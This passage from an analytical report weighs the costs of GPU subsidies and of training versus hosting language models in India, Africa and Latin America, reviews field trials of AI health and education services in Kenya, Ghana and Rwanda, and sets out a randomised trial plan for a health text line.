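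Users pay less than that. The price usually given is about ₹65 (72 US cents) an hour, an average that includes weaker chips. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that vouchers typically cover 40% to 60% of the cost. With a 40% voucher, an H100 costs ₹84 an hour, and the cost of the one-billion-parameter run falls from $12,600 to about $3,900. Teams training foundation models, general models that others can build on, get their computing free, according to *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* (Outlook Business). *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (Free Press Journal) reports that the state may take a small share of Sarvam in return.

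Indian start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply, and large requests get extra review. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, and had picked 20 proposals for new models, eight of them for small models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The mission's pool holds over 38,000 GPUs, so 9.3 million hours would use all of it for about ten days. Sarvam's grant alone was about 17.5 million hours, so that total cannot include it, but the two together would still use the whole pool for only about a month.

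A senior official told Business Standard in October that India's uptake of GPUs was too low, and the government now plans to let suppliers sell GPU time abroad. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Low uptake and a shortage can coexist if the chips in the pool do not suit the people who need them. Singh's interviewees complained about leases capped at seven days, past breakdowns at a public supercomputer, and too many chips better suited to running models than to training them. To finish within a seven-day lease, the one-billion-parameter run needs 25 H100s at once. With fewer, the developer would have to pause and reapply each week.

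In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of time in advance. If that covers every chip around the clock at the average bid of ₹115 an hour, it commits about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's budget. This shifts the risk of idle machines from suppliers to taxpayers. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing already takes over 40% of the money even though its price is falling, while text in Indian languages stays scarce. The recent rise in GPU rents weakens the point about price, but the point about scarce text matches the Swahili arithmetic above.

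On a smaller scale, the Indian state of Gujarat now shares GPUs among its departments, public institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reports that Brazil has 92% of Latin America's processing capacity. Chile, which coordinates Latam-GPT, has 2.1% of the region's GPUs, according to Nogales's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (2026).

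Africa's largest planned GPU network is commercial. Cassava's budget of $720 million for up to 12,000 GPUs comes to at least $60,000 each. If customers use the GPUs 70% of the time for five years, Cassava has to charge about $2 an hour for each one to recover that sum, not counting electricity and staff. At 25% use, it has to charge about $5.50. Without a subsidy, Cassava cannot come close to the Indian price. Its network will bring GPUs closer to users and perhaps let them pay in local money, but it will do little for a laboratory that cannot pay at all.

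Such a laboratory can still adapt a model. *Designing AI Where Data and Compute Is Limited* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes how Lelapa AI researchers used free Google Colab time to train adapters for 12 African languages. Adapters are small parts added to a model, like those in low-rank adaptation. The adapted models scored close to fully fine-tuned ones at picking out names in text.

### When training is worth it

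Saving on fees is almost never a good reason to train a new model. The health line pays $54 a month to use GPT-6 Luna, so even a model that cost nothing to run would save it only $648 a year. At that rate, recovering the $250,000 cost of a training run the size of SmolLM2's would take almost 400 years, or one year if almost 400 such lines shared the cost.

Better answers can be a good reason to train a new model if the service has already shown that nothing else provides them. It can show this by running the same local-language questions through the strongest hosted models, with retrieval and with a translation step, and finding that all of them miss the pass mark. The service also needs billions of tokens of text that existing models were not trained on. With that text, continuing the training of an open model is the cheaper first attempt, and the test should include general questions to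 check whether the extra training has made the model worse at them. Training from scratch makes more sense when the tokeniser is the problem, or when the model must be much smaller than any suitable open one, as with InkubaLM.

The other legitimate reason to train a new model is to keep control over the text or recordings, as Te Hiku Media insisted on doing. A model trained for this reason does not have to beat other models on a test, but it still has to be good enough to use.

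Some proposals to train a new model have flaws that are visible early. One includes a request for GPUs but doesn't name a test that current models fail. Another has funding for a single training run and none for staff after the launch, though the open models it would compete with improve every few months. A third includes the purchase of hundreds of chips for one project.

Some sponsors of home-grown models have turned to other developers after the launch. In November 2026 Sarvam said it would sell access to other developers' open models, several of them Chinese (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*). The company says that service runs on privately funded GPUs, and the government has denied any misuse of its support, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). The same month, five months after the release of Latam-GPT,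 Chile's government signed an agreement with OpenAI to bring AI into public administration. Customers and civil servants evidently wanted something that the home-grown models did not give them. That does not make the earlier training a mistake, since both countries now have people who know how to train models.

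## Running a field trial and counting the whole cost

A hosted model can answer a question for a fraction of a cent, but a health ministry has to pay for the whole service, and it does so to improve people's health. The figure it needs is the cost of each person helped:

cost per person helped = total cost ÷ (people reached × rise in the share with a good outcome)

A good outcome might be a mother attending a check-up after the birth. If 60% of mothers attend without the service and 65% attend with it, a service that reaches 1,000 mothers leads 50 more of them to attend. Measuring that increase reliably requires a comparison with similar mothers who don't have the service.

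### What the health line costs as a whole

The non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya that is about the same size as the invented health line. It receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, according to Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*. Software answers about 70% of them, and about a dozen nurses handle the rest.

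The table below gives the health line's monthly costs if its nurses also take 30% of questions. As before, each of those questions takes 90 seconds of a nurse's time, at $2 an hour. The table assumes that every answer fits in one text message costing one cent, and that twelve nurses share twelve $150 phones that last two years. It also assumes that a technician earning $1,000 a month spends a quarter of their time on a hosted model or half of it on a local one.

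| Monthly cost | Hosted model (GPT-6 Luna) | Local model (owned computer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | $54 | $71 |
| Text messages | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Nurses | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Nurses' phones | $75 | $75 |
| Connection | $50 | $50 |
| Local-language testing | $610 | $610 |
| Technician | $250 | $500 |
| **Total** | **$8,539** | **$8,806** |
| **Computing's share** | **0.6%** | **0.8%** |

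The testing row uses the $9.17 per assessment that Rutunda, Williams and colleagues paid expert graders in Rwanda, as reported in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026). At that rate, having two graders judge 200 answers twice a year costs about $610 a month, far more than the earlier estimate, which assumed $2 an hour. Collecting the questions also costs money. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a system that judges urgency from patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, puts the requirement at 3,000 clinical sentences written by different people in a patient's own words. Rutunda and colleagues paid nurses about $0.48 to check each question and linguists $1.13 to correct its transcript, so processing 3,000 would cost about $4,800.

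The assumed price of text messages may be too high. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports Jacaranda's estimate that PROMPTS costs 74 cents per woman for her whole time on the service. Women receive about ten messages a month, or 120 in total, in the first year after the birth alone. Even if the whole 74 cents paid for those messages, each would cost 0.6 cents. At that price the health line would save $1,200 a month, and computing would still be under 1% of the total.

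The choice of model or hosting can make computing a large cost again. Using GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, raises computing's share of the total cost to 39%. Hosting one's own model on a platform can cost even more. TechCabal reports that a Kenyan start-up estimates a cost of about $0.20 per query for its model Kaya, which runs on Hugging Face. That would come to $60,000 a month at the health line's volume.

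The third is speech. If the line takes calls instead of texts, and each call lasts two minutes at an assumed two cents a minute, airtime costs $12,000 a month. Hosted speech programs add the $10,350 calculated earlier. The total is about $27,900 with hosted models and $17,800 with free speech programs on the owned computer, if those programs understand the callers. The owned computer would save over a third of the budget, mostly by replacing the hosted speech programs rather than the language model.

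If the text line reaches 100,000 people a month and raises the share with a good outcome by 5 percentage points, it helps 5,000 people at $1.71 each with the hosted model and $1.76 with the local one. Computing accounts for about one cent of either figure. If a cheaper model cut the gain from 5 points to 4, the cost per person helped would rise by more than 40 cents, so switching to it makes sense only if the service still works as well. With Astra, the service would need a gain of about 8 points to match Luna's cost per person helped.

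### What the trials tested

Several services like the health line have now been tested in the field. Most used large models or no generative model at all.

| Service | What answered, and where | How people reached it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rori, Ghana | Language models and prepared lessons, over the internet | WhatsApp on phones at school | Randomised trial, 477 pupils |
| PROMPTS, Kenya, 2021–22 | Message classifier and pre-written replies, on central computers | Text message | Randomised trial, 6,139 women |
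| PROMPTS, Kenya, since then | Adapted Llama 3, in Amazon's cloud | Text message | Usage figures |
| AI Consult, Kenya | GPT-4o, hosted by OpenAI | Clinic computers | Two studies, about 49,500 visits |
| Rwandan study | Five large models | No live service | 506 graded questions |

Rori teaches mathematics through more than 500 short lessons and uses language models to interpret what pupils type. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, randomly assigned five Ghanaian schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week and six to continue as usual. Between February and August 2023, pupils with Rori gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the others. The researchers equate this effect of 0.36 standard deviations to roughly an extra year of learning.

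The result is less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues randomised schools but analysed pupils as if each had been randomised individually. Pupils in the same school share teachers and timetables, so they tend to make similar progress. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in progress, the 477 pupils would provide about as much information as 90 independent ones, and the result would be of borderline statistical significance. About 30% of the Rori group missed the final test, against 20% of the comparison group, and the pupils who dropped out had started with lower scores. The Rori group also had an extra hour of mathematics a week, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the tutor rather than the extra practice.

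Henkel and colleagues put the cost of Rori at about $5 per pupil a year, covering the model, phones and mobile data. That figure depends on many pupils sharing each phone, since a $100 phone that lasts two years and serves ten pupils costs $5 per pupil a year alone. Chukura (2026), in *AI Doesn't Need Perfect Classrooms*, says Rori now reaches more than 40,000 learners.

Vatsa and colleagues tested PROMPTS by randomising 40 health facilities and interviewing women by phone during pregnancy and after the birth. Women at facilities that offered the service did better on five of six groups of measures, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. The share who had the recommended number of postnatal visits rose by 7.4 percentage points from 41%. Women's tendency to seek care for danger signs did not clearly change, although improving it was one of the service's main aims. The women reported all the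 outcomes themselves.

That trial did not test the adapted open model that now answers most questions. At the time, a program sorted messages by topic and urgency and sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases. According to Context, those replies were pre-written until Jacaranda added its own model. AWS (2025) reports that the organisation then taught Meta's Llama 3 Swahili and trained it on more than a million health questions and answers. Even the smallest Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters, and Jacaranda's version runs in the cloud. The text-message channel was certainly cheap. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, which studied an earlier version of the service, reports that more than half of users had phones that could not reach the internet.

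The cost of PROMPTS has grown as its aims have expanded. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* put it at about $2.50 per mother in September 2025, with a target of $1.50 in 2026 through cheaper computing, messaging and enrolment. After adjusting for women who never enrolled, the trial suggests that the service raised the share of enrolled women who had the recommended postnatal visits by about 10 percentage points. The cost for each additional woman who had those visits would then be about $8 at 74 cents per participant, or $26 at $2.50.

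Mulago Foundation also compares the 88% of PROMPTS users who reported at least four antenatal visits with 57% nationally. Such comparisons are misleading because, in the trial, 78% of women at the comparison facilities already had four visits, and the service added only about three percentage points.

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Independent doctors who read the notes judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.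 The research team included staff of Penda and OpenAI.

The randomised trial that followed tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

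The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool. Better notes and cheaper prescriptions are gains, but the trial gives no firm evidence that patients recovered more often.

In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded 5,609 questions in Kinyarwanda. Rutunda and colleagues had five models answer them, and expert graders scored a sample against answers from local doctors and nurses. The best two models, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and all five scored higher than the clinicians. An answer from a model cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, compared with $3.80 for one from a nurse. The graders seem to have favoured the models' longer answers, and nobody observed how health workers used the answers.

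The Rwandan work tested neither a small model nor a live service, although Miranda and colleagues cite it as a successful deployment on local devices. The only specialised medical model it tested, Meditron, has 70 billion parameters and produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models* describes a follow-up in which a model analyses recorded conversations between health workers and patients, without influencing the patients' care.

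Farmer.Chat, an advice service for farmers, and Ask Viamo Anything also test a cheap channel more than a small model. Digital Green launched Farmer.Chat with OpenAI, according to ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa*, and Viamo, as described earlier, uses a large cloud model. Counts of calls and questions can show that people want such a service, but measuring whether it improved farmers' harvests would take a comparison with farmers who had no access.

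### What the record lacks

The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Of the 232 papers that Miranda and colleagues surveyed, 12.8% describe real deployments.

None of the studies above compares a small local model with a large hosted one on the same task. In one of the nearest attempts, HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, fine-tuned Llama models on tens of thousands of questions and answers about pregnancy and vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) tested these models on 200 questions and found a 4.9% improvement over the original model on maternal health. The test measured what the fine-tuning added, but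 it involved no patients.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on a tablet. Its developers timed it only on a flagship device and tested it only in English, although the nurses work in Swahili. Other language models graded its answers. The developers call the lack of a field study the most important gap.

The eye-screening tool described earlier shows what can go wrong between such a test and a clinic. It rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs. If one patient in five gets no result, each usable result costs at least 25% more, before counting repeat visits. For a text service, the equivalent failures are voice messages recorded in noisy markets, answers that arrive after the patient has left, and phones that run out of battery by noon.

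A tool's results also depend on how people use it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which a model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no harm to patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's first notes in 8.0% of visits. So the tool probably prevented more errors than it caused, though not by a large margin. A test on written questions would not have measured either effect.

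### Whether computing is the main obstacle

The World Bank surveys described earlier suggest that it isn't. Firms mostly named lack of knowledge and cost, and governments named data, skills, connectivity and weak support for local languages. But computing was not among the listed answers, so the surveys cannot settle the question.

The health line gives a more direct test. If all its computing were free, its monthly cost would fall from $8,539 to $8,485. The $54 saved would pay for about 27 more hours of nursing, so the surveys seem to be right about text services that have a connection and use a cheap hosted model.

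Penda's first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, reached only about 60% of visits, and many clinicians ignored correct advice. A cheaper model would not have solved these problems. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background, adjusted the alerts to interrupt less often, and trained and encouraged staff to use it. The benefits grew after these changes.

OpenAI gave Penda cloud credits, and Amazon supported Jacaranda, so the best-known projects had help with computing costs, which the surveys leave out. Organisations that could not get such help rarely appear in studies. According to Mulago Foundation, Kenyan counties pay only 10% of the cost of Jacaranda's PROMPTS, and philanthropy pays most of the rest. Computing is among the costs Jacaranda wants to cut.

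Chukura cites a finding that 63% of people in Africa live within reach of mobile broadband but do not use mobile internet. A local model on a clinic computer can help some of them, but only if they know the service exists, trust it, and can read or hear its answers. Chukura also describes projects that work without a connection, such as GlobeDock in Ethiopia, which reaches more than 200,000 pupils partly through memory cards, and Juza AI's offline tutor in northern Kenya. She argues that pilots often fade when they expand nationally without the coaching and budgets to support them.

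Computing therefore seems to be a secondary cost for text services but a major one for services that use speech, frontier models or separately hosted models, and for services in places with no signal. A trial could test this by recording every cost, including the value of anything donated.

### A trial plan for the health line

The ministry wants to know whether the line helps patients and whether a small local model works as well as a large hosted one. One trial can address both questions if it randomises at two levels.

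Of the forty clinics in the trial, twenty chosen at random offer the line now, and the other twenty offer it a year later. Randomising by clinic keeps neighbours from sharing answers across the two groups, provided the clinics are far enough apart. In the PROMPTS trial, the average distance to the nearest facility in the other group was 32 kilometres. At the clinics with the line, a program assigns each user at random to the small or the large model. Both models use the same guideline passages, message length and rules for passing questions to nurses.

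A ministry that doubts it needs a language model should add a group that receives pre-written replies, since PROMPTS achieved its gains with such replies. In a randomised trial reported in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. If the ministry compares the model only with a group that receives no advice, it could credit the model with gains that any source of advice would have produced.

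Randomising each question separately would be cheaper than assigning each user to one model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial that randomised each tutoring session separately, so the same pupils had both the AI tutor and human tutors. This design needed fewer pupils, but it could not show the effect of months with one tutor. Trust in a health line builds up over time, so assigning each user to one model is safer there.

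**Sample.** The number of people needed in each group is

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ (1 − share lost)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The second bracket adjusts for similarities among people at the same clinic, where *m* is the number of people per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clinics. The table assumes 40 people per clinic, ρ = 0.02 and a loss of 10% of participants.

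| Outcome to detect | People needed in total |
| --- | --- |
| A common behaviour rises from 50% to 60% | 1,520 |
| A common behaviour rises from 50% to 55% | 6,170 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 9,150 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 42,600 |

The third row is close to the size of the AI Consult trial, which its designers had planned to detect a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A district can't run a trial that large, but it can afford one the size of the first row, with 38 people from each of 40 clinics. It should therefore choose a common outcome that follows directly from the advice, such as taking a feverish child to a clinic within a day.

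Comparing the two models' answers needs a different calculation, because "no significant difference" in a small sample does not mean that the models are equally good. The ministry should decide beforehand how much worse the small model may be. If both models are right about 85% of the time and the limit is 5 percentage points, the ministry needs about 800 graded answers from each. Although the patient sees only one reply, both models can answer every sampled question, which usually reduces the number needed. Grading 1,600 answers twice would cost about $107 at one minute per grading and $2 an hour, or $29,000 at the Rwandan rate.

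**Measures.** The main outcome should be fixed and published before the trial starts. Interviewers who do not know which group a person is in phone after 14 days, and staff compare a sample of the replies with clinic registers, because people tend to report what they think the caller wants to hear. The other measures are:

- the share of answers that are correct, and the share that are dangerous
- the share of questions that get no usable answer, and why
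- nurses' minutes per question
- every cost in the table above, with donated items at their market price
- results by language, by type of phone and for people who cannot read

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this list. Outcomes such as deaths matter most but depend on many things besides the model, while the quality of an answer is easy to trace to the model but matters only if it changes what people do. Measuring some of each is the best available compromise. The analysis should count people in the group they were assigned to, even if they never used the line. The team should also keep the model version, instructions and guideline passages the same throughout, since an update by the provider halfway through would mean the trial had tested two different systems.

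In the AI Consult trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend suspending the trial. The researchers set no rule for stopping early if the results showed a benefit, partly because clinicians still made every decision. The health line answers patients directly, so it needs a stricter safety rule. It sends questions about doses, pregnancy and sick infants to nurses from the first day.

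Each week a nurse checks 500 automated answers at random, which takes about 12 hours. If four or more are dangerous, the line switches to nurses and pre-written replies until the board has found the cause. If the true rate were two dangerous answers in a thousand, this rule would raise a false alarm about one week in fifty. If it were ten in a thousand, the rule would catch the problem in about three weeks out of four. Each dangerous answer found leads to a same-day call to the patient, whatever the weekly count.

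The board also looks at use after two months. If only 20% of the people invited have asked a question, a 10-point rise across the whole group would require an implausible 50-point rise among users, so the ministry should stop and fix enrolment before continuing. The ministry should not end the trial early because of good results, since early differences are often larger than final ones, and it needs the full year to see what the line costs once the novelty has worn off and the donated credits have run out.
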